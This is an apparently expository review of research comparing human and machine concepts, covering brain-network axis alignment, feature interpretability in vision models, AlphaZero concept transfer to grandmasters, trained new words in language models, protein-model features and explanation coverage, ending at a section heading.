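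How human the results look depends on the test. Xu and colleagues used the activations to sort objects into broad categories with 90.6% accuracy. They also predicted human ratings, such as how fast different animals are, and the correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 kinds of rating. But predictions from the activations matched people's odd-one-out choices only 52.4% of the time, a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling of 67.7%. An older method that gives each sense of a word a fixed vector reached 49.7%.

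Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. The evidence supports this for broad categories and for many properties that we can read out of the model's activations. It is weaker for the finer distinctions people make when they compare three pictures, and it doesn't show whether the model uses "speed" or "size" as an element of its own representations. People could reasonably disagree about whether the model is human-like, depending on whether they care more about categories or individual choices.

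The errors again involved colour and texture. Xu and colleagues also predicted each human dimension from a weighted sum of the model's activations, least accurately for colour, followed by texture and shape. This suggests that part of human colour knowledge lies outside the linear span of these activations, in H−M. They compare this with findings that people blind from birth know much less about the colours of things than sighted people, and suggest that language alone may be an inefficient way to learn such facts, or may leave them out.

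### Do brains and networks share axes?

Researchers can also look for human axes in brain recordings, without asking people to make choices. Most comparisons between brains and networks use measures that ignore rotation, but Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether individual units match in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report that axes are consistent between people, between artificial networks of different designs, and between brains and networks that process the same sense, such as vision.

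De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied this test to 12 language models. They used brain scans of nine people reading 627 sentences. The scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and the researchers kept the most reliable voxels in regions that respond to language.

1. Record each model unit's activation and each voxel's response for every sentence.
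2. Using some of the passages, pair each voxel with the unit whose activation correlates with it most strongly.
3. Measure the correlation between the paired voxel and unit on the remaining passages.
4. Rotate the model's axes at random and repeat the pairing.

Rotating the models' axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both sets. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them would not change the correlation on average.

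The effect is consistent but tiny. A correlation of 0.07 means that a unit explains about half a percent of the variation in a voxel's response, though this is partly because of noise in the scans. A voxel contains a huge number of neurons, so this experiment can't show that single neurons match single units.

De Varda and colleagues also compared the units with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The models' own axes, which correspond to the individual units, again matched these properties slightly better than random axes did, but the best rotation the researchers could find matched them much better than either. A single rotation worked for all 16 sets of properties.

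The units come from the residual stream, whose axes have no special role by design. In smaller models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the optimiser Adam may be responsible.

In vision, the match is closer. De Varda and colleagues report that in later work by Khosla's team, the original axes of image networks and of the brain's sensory areas came much nearer to the best possible alignment. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks, like brains, develop neurons that respond selectively to categories such as faces and food, even though networks lack the survival needs that might explain such neurons in brains. It proposes that the axes help networks perform well when they have to work with nonlinear functions such as ReLU. If so, brains and networks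 could share axes because they face similar constraints, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict.

Agreement also varies between concepts. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) tests axes that researchers named in advance, and scores how well brains and networks preserve differences along each one, relative to shuffled data. Lower scores mean better preservation. The distinction between living and non-living things scored 0.39, and was the best preserved of six main axes in all five people. Axes for whether someone can hold or ride an object, or whether it is made of metal, scored about 0.73 or 0.74. Holding and riding involve the body, so a network trained only on pictures may be less likely to represent these properties as we do, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

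### Can people recognise the features of newer models?

Researchers can also test whether people recognise a network's features. In one kind of test, people see examples that strongly activate a feature and then choose between two new pictures. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), whose team had used this kind of test to compare neurons with dictionary directions, report a flaw in it in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the examples with pictures from the middle of the feature's range, which give almost no information about it. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, perhaps by working out what the feature was *not* about. Subtracting these baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks, so the differences between networks in the team's earlier study may also be unreliable.

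In the new study, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of six networks and selected features that mattered for classifying a shared set of 559 images. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture that strongly activated it and nine natural ones, with heatmaps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture, while others wrote a short description of it. Neither task gave them options to eliminate. The researchers scored how well each description fitted the pictures and how much people agreed with each other. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

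Two of the networks were older designs trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve many purposes. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

| Network | Location score (chance is 50) | Fit of descriptions (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions |
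|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

Every foundation model scored below both ViT-B, the older network of the same size, and the smaller ViT-S. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located those features least accurately and agreed on them least.

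Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would fit Kim's view that machines have concepts we lack. But a feature for a familiar concept can also be hard to recognise if it is active across much of a picture. A feature for "the sort of room where people cook", for example, might be active all over a picture of a kitchen, so people would struggle to say what it picked out. Foundation models tended to have features spread across larger areas, while the networks with the highest scores had features that were active in small areas. The labels used in training may also have pushed the features of ViT-S and ViT-B towards human concepts, since these networks learned to sort images into categories that people had chosen.

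Colin and colleagues also conclude that greater capability doesn't cause the gap, because performance on three kinds of task didn't predict the scores. But they tested only six networks, too few to rule it out. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be statistically significant. For classification and for dividing images into regions, the correlations were between −0.48 and −0.77, so more capable networks tended to have less recognisable features. For the third task, identifying which regions belong to the same object, the correlations were close to zero. DINOv3 is better evidence that a capable model can have recognisable features. It scored much higher than DINOv2, perhaps because its training encourages features that respond to small areas.

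Networks whose similarities matched human judgements more closely on THINGS also had more recognisable features, with correlations of about 0.85. Closer matches on finer distinctions, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, weren't associated with more recognisable features. This pattern is plausible, but the researchers tested more than two dozen correlations on the same six networks, so one or two could have looked significant by chance.

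### Training networks on human judgements

If networks with more human-like similarities have more recognisable features, making a network's similarities more human might make its features more recognisable. Colin and colleagues suggest doing this by training on odd-one-out judgements. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues have trained vision models on human similarity judgements, and Mahner and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such training can make networks more robust and improve their performance on images unlike their training images.

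Suppose, for example, that a network describes pictures by two elements, "brown" and "animal". A brown dog is (2, 1), a white cat is (0, 1) and a brown suitcase is (2, 0). The dog and the suitcase have the largest dot product, 4, so the network picks the cat as the odd one out. Most people would pick the suitcase. If training halves the "brown" coordinate and triples the "animal" one, the dog becomes (1, 3), the cat (0, 3) and the suitcase (1, 0). The dog and the cat now have the largest dot product, 9, so the network picks the suitcase too, although it still uses the same two elements with different weights.

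The same holds for any method that adjusts a network's activations with a single matrix. Rotating the adjusted activations wouldn't change their dot products, so human similarity judgements can determine the new distances but not the axes. The matrix also doesn't create new elements, because if an activation was a sum of certain directions, the adjusted activation is a sum of the adjusted directions with the same coefficients.

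This limits how much such training can correct. A network whose "animal" element also responds to cages can't separate the two by giving that element more or less weight. It needs another element that distinguishes animals from cages. Retraining the whole network could produce one, because its nonlinear layers can compute new properties of the picture. But better predictions of human choices wouldn't show that it had, since reweighting the old elements might have been enough to improve them. Researchers could test for a new element by running the click-and-describe experiments on the same network before and after training, and checking whether its "animal" element still responds to cages.

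## Can people learn machine concepts that have no name?

Training a network on human judgements brings its concepts closer to ours. We could also try the reverse and teach people the network's concepts. This requires finding a concept without knowing what to look for, then teaching it without a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with DeepMind's chess program and four of the world's strongest players. The paper is the final version of their search for M−H, first released in 2023.

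AlphaZero's knowledge of chess overlaps heavily with ours, although it trained without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. A search for concepts that only the machine has must therefore screen out the ones humans already know.

### Finding a direction without a label

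AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates who is winning and suggests promising moves. The search tries sequences of moves and replies, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and selects the line of play with the best prospects. It also leaves a record of the lines it rejected.

Schut and colleagues assume that there is a reason behind each selected line, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the activation space of one layer. They look for it in three steps:

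1. Record the layer's activations at each position along the chosen line. Call them z₁⁺, z₂⁺ and so on.
2. Do the same for a rejected line, which gives z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on.
3. Find the vector v whose entries have the smallest total size, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

The chosen line must beat the rejected one by some positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would meet every condition. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also add conditions from rejected lines that branch off a move or two later, which makes v less likely to fit by accident. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

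The method doesn't need labelled examples, which a concept activation vector does. But like a sparse autoencoder, it favours short descriptions. It favours vectors whose entries have a small total size, and that total depends on the choice of axes, so the method tends to find directions that involve only a few neurons. It could miss a concept spread over hundreds of AlphaZero's neurons.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers looked at positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger version would score about 61% in a match against the weaker one.

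### Can another network learn it?

Many of the resulting vectors fit only a single position or represent nothing useful. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only the concepts they could teach to another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are further positions that met the same conditions. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to reproduce the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

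The researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games to check whether students improve simply by learning from a stronger player. These students improved much less than those trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played a concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after a further 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

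The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. Prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, and some of the gain may have little to do with the particular concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### The novelty score

A useful concept may still be one that people already have. To screen these out, Schut and colleagues ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they calculated a list of perpendicular directions in activation space, starting with the one that accounts for most of the activations. They then compared how well the first k directions from each list could rebuild a concept vector v:

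novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

The error is the squared length of what remains of v after subtracting the best combination of the k directions. A concept passes only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every k the researchers tried.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the concept vector is (1, 1, 2), which has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The directions from human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and those from AlphaZero's games are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0).

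- With one direction each, the human games can rebuild only the first entry, which leaves an error of 1 + 4 = 5. The projection of the concept onto AlphaZero's first direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the error is 6 − 2.2² = 1.16. The novelty score is 3.84.
- With two directions each, both sides can also rebuild the second entry. The errors fall to 4 and 0.16, and the score is again 3.84.

The concept passes because no combination of the human directions includes the third neuron. If a few human games had also varied along that neuron, the human list would have had a third direction, (0, 0, 1). The concept would then have failed, because the three human directions would have rebuilt it perfectly.

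The score compares spans, so it can't establish whether AlphaZero represents a concept as a separate element. The "human" directions come from AlphaZero's activations on positions that people have reached, so they may leave out ideas that a grandmaster understands but that seldom come up in play. The test is also lenient, since a concept passes even if the human directions rebuild 95% of it and AlphaZero's rebuild 96%. The concepts came from AlphaZero's own games, which gave its directions an advantage, and only 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. It would be useful to know how many concepts taken from human games would pass the same test in reverse.

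Schut and colleagues give further evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from its games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while the same number from human games spanned 7,857. In the layer that selects moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions were about equally varied, so the difference arises inside the network. But these figures don't measure how much the two spans overlap. The late layer has 16,384 dimensions, so the two spans could have nothing in common, or the larger could contain the smaller.

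### Four grandmasters

The four players had all held world championship titles, and each studied three or four concepts that the others did not. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last steps at random, and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

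| Player | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players' accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That puts the gain about seven standard errors above zero, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the standard error looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test counts only the direction of each change. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would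 occur about 11% of the time.

Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. They think such experienced players are less susceptible to this because they look for unusual ideas anyway. But the players had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks that learned from random positions. The researchers could have shown some players the solutions for one concept and tested them on another. If those players had improved just as much, they would have learned AlphaZero's style rather than any particular concept.

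Some concepts led to no improvement, but this doesn't show that people can't learn them. Only one player studied each concept, with four puzzles to learn from and about four to be tested on, so one unusually hard puzzle could hide a real gain. Schut and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right.

### What did the players learn?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre of the board. AlphaZero moved the same bishop further forward, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws Black's pawn forward and leaves a weakness next to the king. A few moves later, White can exploit that weakness by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count is 9 points of material for 6. White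 is then better, but would have a losing position if the pawn had not advanced.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and described the plan in the second puzzle as useful but not natural. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common.

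Chess players already knew how to provoke weaknesses, sacrifice queens and reposition pieces, but Schut and colleagues say the combination was surprising. They suspect that people strongly associate certain ideas with certain positions, whereas AlphaZero has fewer such associations and gives less weight to material. If so, the concept would be missing from the human basis but within its span, because it combines ideas people already have.

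The human directions rebuilt these concepts less well, but this doesn't show that people can't work them out from familiar ideas, because the novelty score uses only weighted sums. The area of a rectangle isn't a weighted sum of its width and height, so a test of this kind could count area as new to someone who knew both and could multiply. A plan such as "provoke the weakness if it makes a later sacrifice work" could likewise fall outside the linear span of familiar ideas even if a person could work it out from them. The players needed examples to see it, so these concepts belong with those people can learn through practice or teaching.

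### Training a new word

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles, so they never had to name anything. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that we need new words for machine concepts, tried to make some. They added a word to a language model's embedding, the table that turns words into vectors, and trained it as follows:

1. Give the new word a starting vector, either random or copied from an existing word.
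2. Put the word into requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one response that has the desired property and one that lacks it.
3. Adjust the new vector so that the first response becomes more probable relative to the second.

Training adjusts the new vector e to minimise the average of a loss L(x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is a request and y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses. All the model's other weights stay frozen, so its behaviour is unchanged on requests that don't contain the new word.

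Because the weights are frozen, the word can only bring out something the model could already do with a suitable input. This makes it plausible that the word refers to something in the model, but it doesn't show that the model has a single internal element for it. One input vector could activate many different features in later layers.

Hewitt and colleagues used the method in both directions. They first taught Gemma, a small language model from Google, two human concepts. For one of them, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, Gemma never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", and met them far more often when it used the new word.

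Hewitt and colleagues used the other word to request more varied answers, and tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9 repeatedly. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. With it, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

The third word stood for the model's own standard for a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its answers, and the researchers trained the word to steer Gemma toward the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. When they then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers that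 Gemma scored lowest.

People can learn something about Gemma's standard from these outputs that they could not learn from the word "good" alone. But the effect is small. Gemma gave the "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. Since it gives most answers a 4, the word may be more useful for identifying bad answers than for producing better ones.

### Models that describe their own new words

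We can also learn what a new word means to a model by asking the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple properties in a newer version of Gemma. They then asked it for synonyms of each word and gave it a questionnaire about the answers each word describes. Another model, Gemini, condensed the questionnaire replies into one description.

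A model could easily make such descriptions up, so the researchers put each one back into the request in place of the new word and checked whether it had the same effect. They measured the effect as the share of a gap that it closed:

share closed = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A word that closes 98% of this gap reduces the average to about 2 sentences.

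| Property | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the trained words. That is impressive, because nobody had trained the model to describe the words. But a description can have the right effect without giving the right meaning. The description for wrong answers includes an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. This produces wrong answers, but a person who read it would not guess that the training examples were simply incorrect. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often "like" appeared in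 Gemma's replies. If so, the description came from Gemma's behaviour and not from any account Gemma gave of the word.

Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked even though they seem unrelated to the property. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word.

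This could be a small part of M−H, an association that two models share and people don't. But both models come from Google, so they may share it because of similar training. The researchers also didn't test how people interpret "a lack answer", and some might well take it as a request for a short answer.

Some of the model's other synonyms may reflect where training began more than what the words came to mean. The vectors for four of the words started as copies of the vector for "single". For the one that meant frequent use of "like", the model's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Repeating the training from several unrelated starting words would show which synonyms recur.

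In a final experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for a property that has no human name. An answer has the property if Gemini assigns it a higher probability than it assigns a reference answer. The property appeared in 28% of Gemma's answers when the request explained it with five examples, and in 67% when the request used the trained word. The researchers also trained words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, and could combine all three words in one request. Gemma learned Gemini's concept in this experiment, and people can use the word to control Gemma's answers without understanding the concept themselves.

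### Protein features without a label

In biology, researchers can compare a network's features with a large catalogue of human knowledge. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden ones, as some language models fill in missing words. The catalogue is Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists record what the parts of each protein do. If a sparse autoencoder trained on the model has a feature that matches no entry, that feature might represent something biologists haven't discovered.

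A feature with no label might also represent something people know well. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared features from protein language models with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Control models with random weights had hundreds of features for individual types of amino acid but none for any of the biological concepts, so the matches in the trained models came from learning. One group of features had no Swiss-Prot label, but the proteins that activated it turned out to be glycosyltransferases, a well-known class of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

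Gaps in a database can make a perfectly ordinary feature look foreign. Studies of this kind usually score a match with F1, which combines precision (how many of the places where the feature is active have the label) and recall (how many of the labelled places the feature finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active at 100 places, all of which bind zinc, but the database records only 30 zinc-binding places, all among those 100. Precision is 0.3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.46. This is below a common threshold of 0.5, so the feature would count as unmatched even though it corresponds exactly to a human concept.

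This makes the share of unmatched features hard to interpret. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that also predicts how proteins fold, tested 16,384 features against more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts. Of these features, 13.7% received a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. The paper treats this as a lower bound because every missing annotation counts as a mismatch. It also didn't test the features' effects by removing or adding them, so some unlabeled features may be products of the autoencoder that the model never uses.

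Other methods leave far fewer features unexplained. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of the same size from a different protein model, and GPT-5 agents had written a biological description of every feature in it. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so a description is more valuable if someone can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new proteins. Explaining some features may also require a different catalogue. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) compares features with the geometry of proteins, since models trained only on sequences still learn a lot about shape.

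Larger protein models match more of the concepts that biologists already use. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features from a model with 3 billion parameters matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, while features from a model with 8 million parameters matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The set of concepts shared by humans and the model (M∩H) therefore grew with size, but we can't tell from this count whether the set that only the model has (M−H) grew too.

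Researchers could test whether an unmatched feature is a discovery by taking an old copy of the database, listing the features that match nothing in it, and checking whether biologists have since added labels that fit. They could also change the amino acids where a feature is active and test in the laboratory whether the protein still works. A feature that passed either test would be a concept that the machine represented before people knew it, and that people could learn. Without such tests, most unmatched features could reflect missing labels, undiscovered biology or noise.

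### Patterns that people can't see

The best candidates for concepts that people can't learn come from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues fooled a classifier by making barely visible changes to a whole collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then relabelled each photograph with the class the classifier now gave it, so a typical example looked to a person like a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these examples alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

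The new network got 63% right, where guessing would give 10%. It had learned from patterns that people hadn't noticed, and those patterns do help distinguish cats from dogs. In a stricter version, the researchers gave all the images in a class the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled a frog. Anything visible in the photographs would then mislead the network, yet it still got 44% right. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

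Later work suggests that these features may belong largely to one type of learner, rather than being a part of the world that people miss. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues reported that the features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis. People are also somewhat sensitive to the features. In another 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Slightly more often than chance, participants chose the copy that had been altered to look more like a cat to a classifier.

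Nobody has shown that people couldn't improve with training, as the grandmasters may have done. Even if we can't see a pattern, we may still understand it, as we understand infrared light. A computer can already find non-robust features in any picture, but we don't yet have a short account of what they have in common that would let someone predict, without running the network, which changes will make it label a dog as a frog.

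## What overlap would and would not give to explanation

Someone who asks why a network labelled a dog a frog needs an answer in familiar words, whether or not the network's own elements have names. Like a projection, such an answer keeps the part of the network's state that lies along human concepts and drops the rest, so its quality depends on how the dropped part affected the label.

### A true explanation that covers 15%

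Suppose a bank's network describes each loan applicant by three numbers, measured from the average applicant. The first is income, the second is savings, and nobody has a name for the third. The score is the dot product of these numbers with the direction

w = (3, 4, 12)/13

which has length one because 9 + 16 + 144 = 169 = 13². The bank lends if the score is positive.

If the three numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each contributes to the variation in the score in proportion to its squared weight. Income and savings together contribute 25/169, or about 15%. A letter explaining the decision by income and savings could be clear and correct about both, and still leave the other 85% of the variation unexplained.

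An applicant at (1, 1, −1) has above-average income and savings, which contribute 7/13 to the score. The third number brings the total down to −5/13, so the bank rejects someone whom the explanation would lead us to expect it to accept. A theorem in Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, tells us how often we could predict the decision from the named concepts alone, assuming that everything follows a bell curve:

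accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(variance the named concepts predict / remaining variance)

For the bank, the square root is 5/12 and the accuracy is about 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

These figures depend on the applicants as well as the network. If the third number varied a tenth as much as the others, its contribution would fall from 144 to 1.44, and income and savings would account for 95% of the variation. The explanation would then work for nearly everyone but fail for the rare applicant whose third number was extreme.

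Correlations can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose savings and the third number have a correlation of 0.5. An investigator who fits the score to income and savings gets weights of 3/13 and 10/13, and the fit accounts for 109/217, or about 50%, of the variation. But if an applicant saves one unit more and the third number stays the same, the score rises by only 4/13, because the fitted weight on savings includes some of the third number's effect. The investigator can find this mistake by changing savings alone, but not by checking the fit's predictions on ordinary applicants.

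### Complete, long, partial and misleading explanations

If someone found a name for the third number, the human and machine concepts would overlap fully, and three terms would explain every decision. But full overlap doesn't guarantee short explanations. A network with 10,000 named elements could combine too many of them for anyone to follow.

When human and machine representations have the same span but different bases, a complete explanation exists but may be very long. Suppose a decision depends on a single machine element that mixes 100 uncorrelated human concepts equally. Each concept then accounts for 1% of the variation, so a person who can keep ten in mind gets only 10% of the explanation. That is less than in the bank's case, even though nothing lies outside the human span. Here, though, the person can recover the missing 90% by reading a longer explanation or learning a new word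 for the mixture.

If human concepts cover only part of the machine's span, a longer explanation in those concepts will still be incomplete. The investigator can still measure how much is missing by comparing the explanation's predictions with the network's decisions. The bank could honestly tell applicants that income and savings explain about 15% of the variation in scores and that it can't describe the rest.

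The worst case is a shared name with different meanings. Suppose the bank calls the third number "reliability" because it was high for past customers who paid on time, but it reflects which branch they used. The explanation then seems to cover 100% of the variation, so there is no measured gap from which anyone could tell that it is misleading.

### When a machine element can keep a human name

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe when it is safe to give a machine's elements human names. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one human concept in the input, such as the colour or shape of an object. The person turns a knob, watches which machine element responds, and gives it the knob's name. The machine's elements are aligned with the human concepts if each element Mⱼ can be written as

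Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, Nⱼ)

where G is a single human concept and Nⱼ is random noise. This has to meet two conditions:

- While G stays fixed, changing the other concepts leaves Mⱼ as it was.
- As G increases, Mⱼ on average either always rises or always falls.

The first condition, a form of disentanglement, isn't enough on its own. Suppose an element depends only on a rectangle's width, but its value is 3 for narrow rectangles, 1 for medium ones and 2 for wide ones. Someone who called it "width" would expect wider rectangles to have higher values, and would be wrong in two of the three comparisons. The second condition rules out such elements.

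Training on human labels doesn't guarantee alignment. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, a network learns to predict the shape and size of a small white figure from fully labelled pictures. A second model then predicts whether the figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left of the picture, using only the first network's outputs for shape and size. Neither should help, but such models can do better than chance because information about position has leaked into those outputs. Checking the outputs against the shape and size labels may miss this, since they can be accurate and still contain information about position.

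Alignment also depends on the person. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and meaningless to the patient, so Marconato and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular human observer.

These conditions protect against misleading names but not omissions. Even if the bank's elements for income and savings satisfied both conditions perfectly, an explanation using them would still cover only 15%.

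### When a missing concept disturbs the others

An unnamed concept can also disrupt the relationships between named ones, a problem Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. Along the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving further from the other. But someone who descends below the surface of a round Earth can get closer to both at once. A network that also represented depth would therefore relate the two distances in a way that made no sense to the traveller.

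To measure frustration, the researchers train three models on the same activations. One is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a few human concepts and then bases its decision on those alone. The others are a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier. Each named concept and each autoencoder feature has a direction, and two named concepts r and l are frustrated by a feature j if

sign(similarity of r and l) ≠ sign(similarity of r and j × similarity of l and j)

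For example, two concept directions 120 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of −0.5. A feature halfway between them has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The signs conflict because the concepts have negative similarity to each other but positive similarity to the feature. The size of the conflict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the pair's score is the largest such value over all features.

A large enough dictionary will contain a feature that conflicts with almost any pair, so a positive score means little by itself. Parisini and colleagues compare scores between situations. They also replace ordinary cosine similarity with one that gives more weight to directions affecting the classifier's output near its decision boundary.

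In 50 simulations of the traveller's problem, this weighted score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.0054), while the ordinary cosine score did not clearly differ between the two (p = 0.118). The researchers then generated 600 artificial datasets, controlling how the hidden concepts related to the known ones. Frustration made the concept bottleneck models less accurate and distorted the relationships between their concepts. The ordinary classifiers did about as well when hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones as when they reinforced them, so frustration hadn't made the task itself harder.

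A hidden concept can have this effect in the bank example. Suppose savings and the third number both raise the score but have a correlation of −1/3. In a fit that uses only income and savings, the weight on savings is (4 − 12/3)/13 = 0. Savings would then drop out of the explanation, although the network uses them, and the explanation's accuracy would fall from 63% to 58%.

Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns. In the headlines, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both increase with a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The bird task used concepts for white upperparts, gull-like shape and solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the third concept to the bottleneck model reduced the frustration between the first two.

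This evidence is thin. Each test compared ten versions of a model trained on overlapping portions of the data and gave p = 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew would conflict. The results suggest that the score can detect when a known human concept is missing, but nobody has yet used it to find a concept that people didn't have.

### Faults in the tools for finding concepts

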